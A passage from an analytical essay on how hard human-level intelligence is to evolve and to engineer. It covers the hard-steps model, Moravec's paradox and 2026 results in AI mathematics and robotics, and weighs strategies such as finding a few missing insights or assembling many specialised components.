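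In the extreme case the factor is 10<sup>1000</sup>, which would outweigh almost any discovery in biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that this preference has limits. Intelligence took billions of years to appear on Earth and nobody has seen aliens, so it cannot evolve too quickly or be too common. They also note that Self-Indication has consequences many people find absurd. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. Self-Indication strongly supports the case for AI almost regardless of what happened on Earth, so the details of evolutionary history matter much more to someone who reasons by Self-Sampling.

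### What crows and octopuses add

Anyone who asks how hard intelligence was to evolve must have ancestors in whom it evolved, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee clever animals on other branches of the family tree. Octopuses use tools and learn well, yet the last ancestor they shared with humans was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. It is therefore unlikely that complex learning and memory depended on a rare accident, at least once animals had nervous systems.

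Shulman and Bostrom caution that an octopus may solve problems with mechanisms that could never develop into human thought, just as a chess program that beats every human cannot be extended to other kinds of work. They add that all these animals inherited neurons from one source, and that neurons might have been a lucky accident. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use inherited light-sensitive proteins called opsins.

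For the fifth premise, the main limitation is that no other lineage has independently reached human-level intelligence. Convergent evolution supports the view that the older base was likely to evolve, but it provides little evidence about the human addition, where the selection effect applies in full. The lack of a second case is not strong evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve either, because the first species to build a technological civilisation may prevent other such species from evolving.

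### Hard steps

The timing of human evolution is another clue to how hard the search was. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that the time humans took to evolve is similar to the time the Sun can support life, although the life of a star has no obvious connection with the speed of evolution. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. In that case, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would tend to do so late.

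He supposed that such planets have to pass one or more *hard steps*. A step is hard if, once its prerequisites are in place, its expected waiting time is longer than the whole period in which the planet can support life.

Shulman and Bostrom recount an example the economist Robin Hanson used to explain an odd consequence of this. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails, and you hear only about those who succeed. In a typical success, the two easy locks take a few seconds and a few minutes, while the other three take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. You can't tell from these times which of the three was the hardest. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about as long in successful attempts, because the sample excludes anyone who took more than an hour.

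The time left over, however, is evidence of how many hard locks there were. In successful attempts, the time left after the last lock opens is on average about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. If there had been a hundred hard locks, successful people would nearly always finish with only seconds to spare.

The same reasoning limits the number of hard steps on Earth. Among planets that complete n hard steps within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is

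(t/T)<sup>n</sup>.

The timing of human evolution fits badly with a long series of lucky accidents. Suppose the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and humans appeared after 4.4 billion. Among similar planets that complete every hard step while habitable, 80 per cent would have finished by then if there were one step, 21 per cent if there were seven, and about 1 per cent if there were twenty.

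### At most one since the chimpanzee split

Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that no more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human line split from the chimpanzee line. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last produced humans. The other six could have fallen at any time in the previous 4,400 million years, so the chance that at least one fell in the last six million is

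1 − (1 − 6/4,400)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.8 per cent.

This counts against theories on which the human mind required several extremely improbable inventions, but it does not rule out a single one. In the model, observers appear soon after the last hard step, so if producing observers was itself hard, they should expect to find a hard step in their recent past. Carter's own list included a "final breakthrough in cerebral development". The model also sets no limit on how improbable that step was. If human thought depends on a single mechanism, as Deutsch believes and as Berwick and Chomsky believe in a different way, evolution could have needed extraordinary luck to find it.

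A step with an expected wait of 100 million years would also be very difficult, though it would not count as "hard", because the Earth had billions of years available. Such a step has about a 6 per cent chance of happening within any six million years, which is unlikely but plausible. Six million years, the time since our line split from chimpanzees, may also understate the wait, because the step could have become possible before the split. Many species of ape could have had the necessary background for tens of millions of years before the step happened in one of them.

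Suppose an engineer has a working simulation of an ape and relies on natural selection to produce such a step. If an ape's brain performs a third of the 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second that Cotra assigns to a human's, simulating a population of 10,000 apes for 100 million years would take about 10<sup>34</sup> operations, roughly a hundred million times the 10<sup>26</sup> estimated above for training a model in 2026. Modern training methods learn far more from each trial than natural selection does, so this is not a forecast of how much computation AI will need. But it shows that a step can be "not hard" in Carter's sense and still take far too much computation to find by blind search.

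Some kinds of luck would also not show up in the timing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first kind to appear takes over and usually cannot be developed into a human-level brain. Human-level intelligence would then evolve only on planets that happened to get a suitable kind, and it would not be delayed there. Our ancestors could have been lucky in this way several times without any of those events counting as a hard step. This sort of luck should worry engineers less, since they can abandon a design that can't be improved enough and start again.

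### A challenge to the whole model

Carter's argument assumes that nothing in particular held evolution back. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) proposes that the environment did. For most of its history, the Earth was unsuitable for humans and for some of the life forms that had to precede them. Large changes such as the build-up of oxygen took geological ages. On this view, each new kind of life appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed it, so humans would have arrived late without being improbable.

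The usual candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which people take as a sign that it was improbable. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. Earlier or parallel cases may have died out without a trace. For instance, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired the structures they use for photosynthesis more than a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately about 100 million years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them. Alternatively, the first species to succeed may occupy the available niche or destroy the conditions that others would need. Humans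 may have prevented the Neanderthals from succeeding in one of these ways.

These explanations weaken the inference that something was improbable because it happened only once, but they are less persuasive for human intelligence than for photosynthesis. Mills and colleagues stress that other animals have precursors of every human ability, but this does not show that the last step was easy. Neanderthals can't be counted as an independent second case, because they may have inherited their abilities from the ancestor they shared with us. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not disproved it.

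In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of the steps might have been waiting for the right conditions, but argues that the overall pattern still needs explaining. The gaps between the great changes in life on Earth are roughly equal to one another and to the billion years or so that Earth will remain habitable. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, whereas on the environmental account it looks like a coincidence. Hanson also asks why the universe appears empty if intelligence arises readily on planets like ours. If it does, some other barrier would have to stop civilisations from spreading.

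The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Hard steps are evenly spaced only when averaged over many planets. They occur at random times on any one planet, and with five steps the standard deviation of the gaps should be about 85 per cent of their mean. Mills and colleagues report a mean gap of 0.84 billion years with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, or 24 to 48 per cent. The actual gaps are more regular than the model predicts, perhaps because some researchers used even spacing as a test when choosing the steps. Hanson's point about the apparently empty universe is harder to answer. However, the barrier could lie at the origin of life or after the rise of civilisation, and neither would mean that human intelligence is hard to design.

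If Mills and colleagues are right, much of the four billion years before humans passed because the planet had to change first. An engineer does not have to wait for oxygen to build up, so that delay is not evidence of how hard a mind is to design. But their account would make human intelligence likely only over geological time and with whole populations of working animals to build on, and an engineer has neither.

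## Whether abilities that evolved later are easier for AI

The successes and failures of about seventy years of AI research are a second kind of evidence about how hard the search is. Rodney Brooks inferred from his timeline that late additions to the human mind are the easy part. If so, machines should have mastered recent abilities such as mathematics before old ones such as seeing and grasping, and to a large extent they did. But recent abilities also tend to come with plenty of training data and answers that a computer can check, so recency may not be why machines mastered them first.

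### Moravec's paradox

*Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes how the first AI programs played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people. Researchers then connected cameras and mechanical arms to more powerful computers running larger programs, but these systems could only sometimes find and pick up a block. A Stanford robot called the Cart computed for 15 minutes before moving each metre and took about five hours to cross a large room.

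In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec generalised from such cases, writing that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*.

Moravec also offered an evolutionary explanation. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain "a billion years of experience" about the world and how to survive in it. People are so good at seeing and moving that both look easy. He described abstract thought as a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that people have not yet mastered. He thought it was "not all that intrinsically difficult" and only seems difficult when people do it.

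The explanation could be wrong even if the observation is right. Computers of the 1980s might have failed at vision because it needs far more computation than draughts, regardless of when it evolved. Moravec's dates also need adjusting, since animals have had nervous systems for a little over half a billion years, and chimpanzees' ability to revise their beliefs suggests that some reasoning is millions of years old. But seeing and moving are still much older than mathematics.

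"Easy for AI" can mean either that a machine can do a task at all or that it can match people at it. A calculator beats everyone at long division partly because people are so bad at it. Long natural selection for an ability makes people better at it, which raises the standard a machine has to meet, even if the task itself is simple. Moravec's explanation therefore explains more convincingly when machines will match people than how hard a task is in itself.

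### Erdil's refined version

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compared how much computation brains and machines use to learn. He estimated that a brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. A person lives roughly a billion seconds by age 30, so learning to be an adult takes 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least that much computation and far more data than a person does, so Erdil concluded that the brain must have better learning algorithms for the tasks where people were still better.

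Erdil expected evolution to have refined these algorithms most for abilities that are both old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Communication is old, but he argued that it faced little selection before humans, because an animal gains little from communicating well if others of its species communicate badly. That would explain why computers exchange information so much faster than people do. General reasoning is valuable but too recent for evolution to have refined it much.

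Erdil proposed using variation among people to gauge how much selection an ability has faced. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician might, for genetic reasons, be ten times as productive as another. A wide gap between the median person and the best after equal training therefore suggests that selection has done little to refine the skill and that AI will master it early. Erdil treated this gap as one signal among many.

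How much people differ in an ability is weak evidence of how recently it evolved. In 1992 the biologist David Houle compared many animal traits and found that those most closely tied to reproduction, such as the number of offspring, had more genetic variation relative to their average than body measurements did, so strong selection does not always make a trait uniform. Face recognition is old and useful, yet some people with healthy eyesight cannot recognise their own relatives by face, while others remember faces they saw once years ago.

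Erdil used these ideas to predict which work AI would automate first:

| Work | Erdil's prediction | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Earlier | Recent; large gap between typical and best researchers |
| Software engineering | Earlier | Recent; plenty of public code to learn from |
| Novels, music and digital art | Earlier | No older than language; plenty of examples |
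| Senior management that people can do remotely | Partly, by making managers more productive | Recent; wide variation, but little data and legal obstacles |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Later | Heavy demands on perception and dexterity |

He did not expect all work done in person to resist automation. Teachers and pharmacists usually work face to face, for example, but their jobs do not require complex movement.

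### Narayanan's objections

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects both the observation and its explanation. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox by sampling tasks and comparing how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but ignore those that are easy for both, such as judging the brightness of a picture, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

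A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 of each kind. Knowing how hard a task is for people then reveals nothing about how hard it is for AI, and the correlation is zero. Now suppose researchers discuss all 50 tasks on which people and AI differ but only five of each of the other two kinds. Among the 60 tasks they discuss, the correlation is

(5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / (30 × 30) ≈ −0.67,

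which looks like strong support for the paradox.

This is a good objection to the slogan that what is hard for people is easy for AI. It is a weaker objection to the evolutionary claim, which is about how old an ability is. A fair test of that claim would sample abilities by age, and would count predicting share prices, for example, as a recent ability that AI has not mastered.

Narayanan's second objection is that computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, improved suddenly around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind the breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but researchers had yet to use graphics chips to train neural networks. They also needed many examples. The network that made the breakthrough learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

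His third objection is that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill. Moravec had praised STRIPS, the planning program that controlled the robot Shakey. Such programs worked in small worlds with fixed rules and failed in ordinary situations, where reasoning depends on common sense. If common sense rests on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, a machine could not learn to reason without that knowledge. Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

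### Mathematics and open-ended research

Erdil's prediction about mathematics came true within two years. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen without an outside force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

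Later that month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. The determinant can be calculated in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The proofs show that, although the permanent looks almost the same, no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate it that efficiently.

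In mathematics, these results refute Narayanan's claim that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. But they fit his suggestion that AI reasoning is limited by a lack of *verifiers*, ways to check quickly and accurately whether an answer is good. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but no program can do the same for a legal argument.

AI's record on open-ended research is closer to what Narayanan described. R&D World reported in September 2026 on AI agents that each had six days and $3,000 to carry out a research project. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments. Their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject". Research is as recent as mathematics in evolutionary terms, so recency alone does not make an ability easy for AI.

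STRIPS had logic without common sense, but a language model learns both from the same human text, so the proofs do not show that reasoning can be separated from older abilities.

### Vision and driving

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when answers had to be consistent across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text questions.

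This partly supports Moravec, since most of the mistakes still come from vision, an ability hundreds of millions of years old. But Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that were easy for people and that some model had already got wrong, so it samples only one of Narayanan's four kinds of task. It shows what kind of mistake remains on such questions, but it doesn't show how hard vision is compared with mathematics. The scores also show that AI now sees well enough to answer nearly all the exam's questions correctly at least once.

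Driving combines old abilities, such as judging distance and avoiding obstacles, with traffic rules that are about a century old. Waymo's cars now give more than half a million driverless rides a week. In the company's own analysis of over 270 million miles, they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). But they still cope badly with some unusual situations that a person would handle. Earlier in November, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure.

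### Robots in homes and factories

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, judged how well robots could do 14 practical tasks without human control:

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting underwater sites |
| Limited real-world use | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding simple laundry; tidying a bedroom |
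| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots are better at getting around than at handling objects, which is the reverse of what evolutionary age predicts. Animals were navigating hundreds of millions of years before primates had hands. Rivière and Denain explain the gap in more practical terms. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but it cannot pick up a glass. Moving around also involves fewer contact forces, and movement skills learned in simulation transfer better to the real world.

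A defender of Moravec could reply that engineers have avoided the old problem by using wheels, propellers and satellite positioning instead of legs and an animal's sense of direction. That is true of most delivery robots, and it weakens the comparison. It also shows that engineers can sometimes match an old ability without copying the design that evolution took so long to refine.

Household robots have improved since February. In September the robot company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed 56 per cent of the trials, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Under the test's strict standard, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and any safety intervention by a person counted as failure,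 according to the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech (腾讯科技), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. Even so, a household could not rely on a robot that fails almost half the time. Figure's rival 1X sells a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote human expert to supervise difficult jobs.

Factories are easier because their owners can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. Salvador describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina in which a Figure robot positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding, about 72 an hour. BMW added safety barriers and partitions for it. Five million industrial robots were working worldwide in 2025, but most follow fixed routines, so their number is weak evidence that AI has matched human dexterity.

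### Language models that control robots

The newest advances in handling objects have come from general language models. The robotics company XDOF tests systems on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of trials and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent two months later. The newer model was the first to tie a knot and to unfold a T-shirt. Earlier systems had failed in all 143 valid attempts at these tasks.

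Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among all robot controllers, ahead of systems designed for the purpose. These models control a robot by writing code, and among the 21 tested, the better programmers were usually better at robotics (rank correlation 0.81). So a recently invented human skill has helped machines with a very old one, the reverse of the order Brooks recommended.

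GPT-6.2 Astra, however, is much better at controlling robots than its programming scores predict. Its rating is 382 points above the trend, which means its odds of outscoring a rival are about nine times what the trend predicts. Playground suggests that companies may have started training their models specifically for robots, though public results cannot confirm this.

The models are still slow and unreliable. The best one fully completes one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. In a simulated contest, slightly older models beat specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space but lost at opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold the handles, it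 lifted the pot properly with both hands.

As of December 2026, the order Erdil predicted still holds. AI has proved theorems that no person had proved, but robots cannot reliably make a bed. His forecast deserves more credit than Moravec's account, which explained what had already happened. But language models were already good at mathematics and programming in late 2024, so someone who knew nothing about evolution could have made the same forecast by extending the trend.

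### Other explanations for the same pattern

**Training data.** The internet holds a vast amount of text and code but few records of how hands move. Figure's test is the best evidence that this shortage matters. The company trained two systems with the same design and the same examples of the three chores, but only one also learned from its large collection of recorded human behaviour. That system completed 56 per cent of the trials, and the other completed 9 per cent. Folding towels requires equally old abilities of both systems, so evolutionary age cannot explain the difference.

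Some researchers doubt that more data will be enough. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls the idea fundamentally flawed, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that methods that work for language do not work for robots. Figure's result shows that data helps a great deal, but it does not show that data will make robots reliable.

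Evolution may also explain why people need so little practice. A child learns to fold a towel after a few demonstrations, while Figure's collection grows by nearly six years of recordings a day. How soon a machine catches up may then depend on how much data engineers can give it to make up for its less efficient learning.

A program can check proofs or test code millions of times during training. Automatic checking, unlike evolutionary age, explains why AI is good at mathematics but weak at choosing research projects.

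Balance is at least as old as grasping, but robots can practise it in simulation more easily than they can practise folding cloth. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the part of the company's earlier system that controls balance learned in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel, and then worked on real robots. By contrast, XDOF can run 480 real trials a day on six robot stations.

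Narayanan suspects that the paradox mainly reflects what AI researchers have found worth working on. Companies now spend heavily on movement too. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. But money does not guarantee quick results. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Companies also invest where they expect success, so investment can result from a task being easy as well as cause progress.

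| Ability | Evolutionary age | Data | Automatic checking | Cost of trials | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Recent | Plentiful | Yes | Low | Has solved problems that people had not |
| Choosing and carrying out research | Recent | Few records of how people do it | Rarely | Often high | Weak |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Old | Plentiful | Yes, against labels | Low | Strong, with some persistent errors |
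| Balancing | Old | Produced in simulation | Yes | Low | Good |
| Handling cloth and small objects | Old | Scarce | Difficult | High | Improving but unreliable |

In these five cases, the availability of data, reliable checks and easily repeated trials predicts AI's results better than the age of the ability does. AI has done well at the two old abilities that machines can practise easily, and badly at the recent one that lacks reliable feedback. But five hand-picked cases cannot settle the question, and Narayanan's complaint about selective examples applies to this table too.

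### How to separate age from the other causes

A better test would use abilities for which these explanations predict different results. Recent skills with little training data are especially useful, because AI should do well at them if Moravec's explanation is right and badly if the data explanation is right.

The closest existing test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar abstract games in which players must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track events. This counts against the idea that AI needs many examples of a particular task. But the model had learned from a great deal of text about other games and puzzles, and it could try moves easily and got quick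 feedback. Its success could therefore have explanations other than how recently the relevant human abilities evolved.

Researchers could go further and invent pairs of games with the same hidden rules. In one version, players would see symbols and take turns, and in the other, they would track and catch moving objects in a simulated world. Both versions would be new, cheap to run and automatically scored. Each model would get the same amount of practice. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) does this by allowing five practice attempts per task and letting a model keep only the notes and code it wrote.

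Researchers would measure how far AI falls behind people in each version. Suppose a model scores 5 points less than people with symbols and 30 points less with moving objects. Moravec's explanation predicts a larger gap with moving objects, and here it would be 25 points larger. Researchers could then train the model on recordings of other movement games and see how much of that 25-point difference disappears. If nearly all of it did, a shortage of data would be enough to explain the model's weakness.

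People have also practised catching things since infancy, so a remaining difference could come from that practice rather than from evolution. Giving players an unfamiliar body to control, such as a simulated octopus arm, would reduce the advantage of practice, but it might also prevent them from using some of their evolved abilities.

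## Research strategies that follow from the argument, and against it

AI has done best where data are plentiful and a computer can check the answers, but researchers disagree about what to try next. Some want to find a few missing components, some want to assemble many specialised tools, some want to enlarge a general-purpose learner, and some want to automate the search for designs. Many people combine these strategies, but each relies on different premises of the original argument.

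| Strategy | What researchers must find | Premises it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Find a few missing components | A short list of ideas | The missing part is small and separable, and machines already have the older base or can do without it |
| Assemble many tools | A long list of mechanisms and ways to connect them | The parts are separable, but no small addition is enough |
| Enlarge a general learner | One learning method, plus data and computing power | The learner can acquire the older abilities from data or do without them |
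| Automate the search | A process that proposes and tests designs | The search is affordable |

### Ten parts or a thousand

Suppose a mind needs ten components and engineers have ten options for each. If a design works only when all ten choices are right, and every other design fails equally badly, the engineers may have to test all 10<sup>10</sup> combinations. If they can judge each component by itself, they need at most 10 × 10, or 100 tests. At ten minutes per test on one computer, 100 tests take about 17 hours, and 10<sup>10</sup> tests take about 190,000 years.

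The formula for yes-or-no choices in brain design extends to this case. With n components, k options for each, and groups of g that engineers have to test together, the search takes at most

(n/g) × k<sup>g</sup>

tests.

| Components | Size of each group | Most tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

A thousand separable components take a millionth as many tests as ten inseparable ones, so the size of the search depends more on how separable the components are than on how many there are.

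To judge a component individually, engineers need to test it inside a larger system, as a mechanic tests a carburettor by fitting it to a working engine and seeing whether the engine runs better. The system must already work well enough for one good change to raise its score.

AI research lies between the extremes in the table. In 2017 Matteo Hessel and colleagues combined six published improvements to a program that learned to play Atari video games, and the combination beat the earlier programs. When they removed the improvements one at a time, some removals lowered the median score a lot and others made little difference, perhaps because the remaining improvements had some of the same effects. Other researchers had already found that each improvement helped separately, so the team did not have to search for all six at once.

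### A few missing components

John Carmack, who programmed the video game *Doom* and later founded the AI company Keen Technologies, said in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* in 2023 that it felt as if AI was "a half-dozen more insights" away from matching biological agents. He expected the program to take a few tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write.

Carmack reasons from the size of the genome. A person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte, and he puts the brain's share at about 40 megabytes, "not tightly coded". At 40 characters a line, that is a million lines of text, while his estimate of 30,000 lines comes to only 1.2 megabytes. He therefore also assumes that the brain's instructions are about thirty times as long as they need to be. He counts the whole brain and not just what evolution added in humans, so his argument does not depend on human abilities being recent.

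A short program can still take a long time to find. If there are a hundred candidates for each of the six insights, researchers need at most 600 tests when each insight helps by itself, but they may need a trillion if nothing works until all six are in place.

Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and an innate steering subsystem, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that one main discovery is still to come, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm whose connections start out random. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and nobody knows how it works. He adds that the genome is small, that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design.

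Byrnes guesses that a machine with this core could learn to perform at a human level using about one gaming graphics chip. He also thinks that once such a machine did anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further work might make it far better than people at nearly everything.

One critic replied that Byrnes's evidence is compatible with some twenty separate innovations, each hard to find, and that the genome has plenty of room for them. The brain evolved in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful when it appeared. A machine with only some of them might therefore be a general intelligence that is very expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled person. Byrnes answered that a half-finished machine might only do things that language models can already do, so it would impress nobody until it was almost complete.

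In the critic's version, the design is longer but easier to find, because researchers could discover twenty useful innovations one at a time. The design is simple in Byrnes's version, but researchers would see few signs of progress on the way to it. He accepts that finding the core may take a lot of work, but says an answer can be hard to find without being complicated. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

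Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, gives a reason to doubt that AI could go from the lowest human level of intelligence to the highest with little work just because human brains are similar. She imagines a yard of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. An afternoon of repairs could make a slow one fast. But someone whose home-made car has just matched the slowest rocket car should not expect to catch the fastest by evening, because even a broken rocket car, unlike the home-made one, has almost all the design of a fast one. If people differ in intelligence largely because of harmful mutations, their brains are like the rocket cars, and the similarity between them does not show how quickly engineers could take AI across the human range.

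Researchers might shorten the search by studying the brain. Byrnes argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that they need to learn what a circuit does, not how it does it. His example is a group of about thirty neurons in crustaceans that biologists have studied for decades without fully explaining. Its job is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. The example favours his argument because a rhythm is easy to specify, whereas nobody can yet describe the function of a patch of human cortex precisely enough to program it.

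A reader of that essay suggested that what humans have and rats lack is probably easier to build than a rat. A rat needs hundreds or thousands of finely tuned survival behaviours from birth, while the machinery behind human intelligence can learn many subjects. This is the opposite of Anthony Zador's view that the mouse is the hard part. Byrnes replied that humans also have many new social instincts outside the cortex. He thinks those will be hard to understand, but that a general intelligence may not need them.

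### Building in core knowledge

Other short lists of what machines should start with consist of basic knowledge about the world. In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that machines should start with something like an infant's grasp of physics and psychology, and learn by building causal models out of reusable parts. They pointed out that a well-known program had practised each Atari game for about 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as the human players.

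François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019 that fair comparisons between people and machines should assume only four kinds of starting knowledge: objects, agents with goals, numbers, and basic geometry. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (2021), want engineers to build in frameworks for time, space, causality, physical objects and people.

Most of this knowledge is old in evolutionary terms. Apes keep track of hidden food and predict what others will do, and even fish judge quantities. Engineers who build this knowledge into AI systems are supplying part of what evolved before humans did, so these proposals follow more from Brooks's reading of evolutionary history than from Deutsch's.

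It is also less clear now that engineers have to build such knowledge in. Marcus and Davis gave the example of a language model that could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Current models answer such questions easily. The best ones also do well on Chollet's newest puzzles, although nobody gave them a separate part for reasoning about objects or numbers. But they learned from far more data than any child receives, so built-in knowledge might still reduce the amount of data a model needs.

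### Many specialised tools

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought every short list would fail. Marcus and Davis quote his remark about what makes people intelligent: "The trick is that there is no trick." In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described a mind as a large collection of simple agents. Drinking a cup of tea, for example, takes agents for grasping, balancing, thirst and movement. Tooby's iron law of intelligence leads to the same strategy.

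Marcus and Davis support modular design by comparing two driving systems. Nvidia's 2016 system used a single network to turn camera images into steering. It could only keep to a lane, and a person usually had to intervene within a few hours. Waymo's more modular system could change lanes and drive from one place to another. But Waymo's system also had more sensors and detailed maps, so the comparison does not show how much the modules helped.

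The economist Robin Hanson compares a general brain to the chemistry of a single-celled organism. Some cells can live in many environments because they make more enzymes than they need in any one of them, and can combine these enzymes in new ways. Hanson suspects that human brains are similarly flexible because they have a very large set of tools and simple ways to search for useful combinations.

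Spare parts can make such a search easier. Hanson cites a study in which simple logic circuits with sixteen gates could readily evolve new functions, but those with four could not.

Hanson thinks human ancestors may have crossed a threshold when they had collected or refined enough tools to copy behaviour reliably, which let culture accumulate. The last addition could then have been small, as the second premise requires. But an engineer who reproduced only that addition would lack the other tools needed to copy behaviour reliably.

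The AI researcher Jeff Clune (2019) thinks connecting the parts would be harder than finding them. His paper *AI-GAs* lists more than fifty candidate building blocks, from kinds of memory to methods of exploration, and he warns that many more may be missing. One version of a part may work well with some parts and badly with others. When a machine with hundreds of parts fails, engineers may not be able to tell which one to fix. The successful combinations Clune knew of had only about six to thirteen parts.

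Clune worries that the parts will not be separable, which would greatly increase the number of tests needed. At ten minutes per test, checking a thousand parts individually would take a week, but checking even just the 499,500 pairs for conflicts would take nine and a half years.

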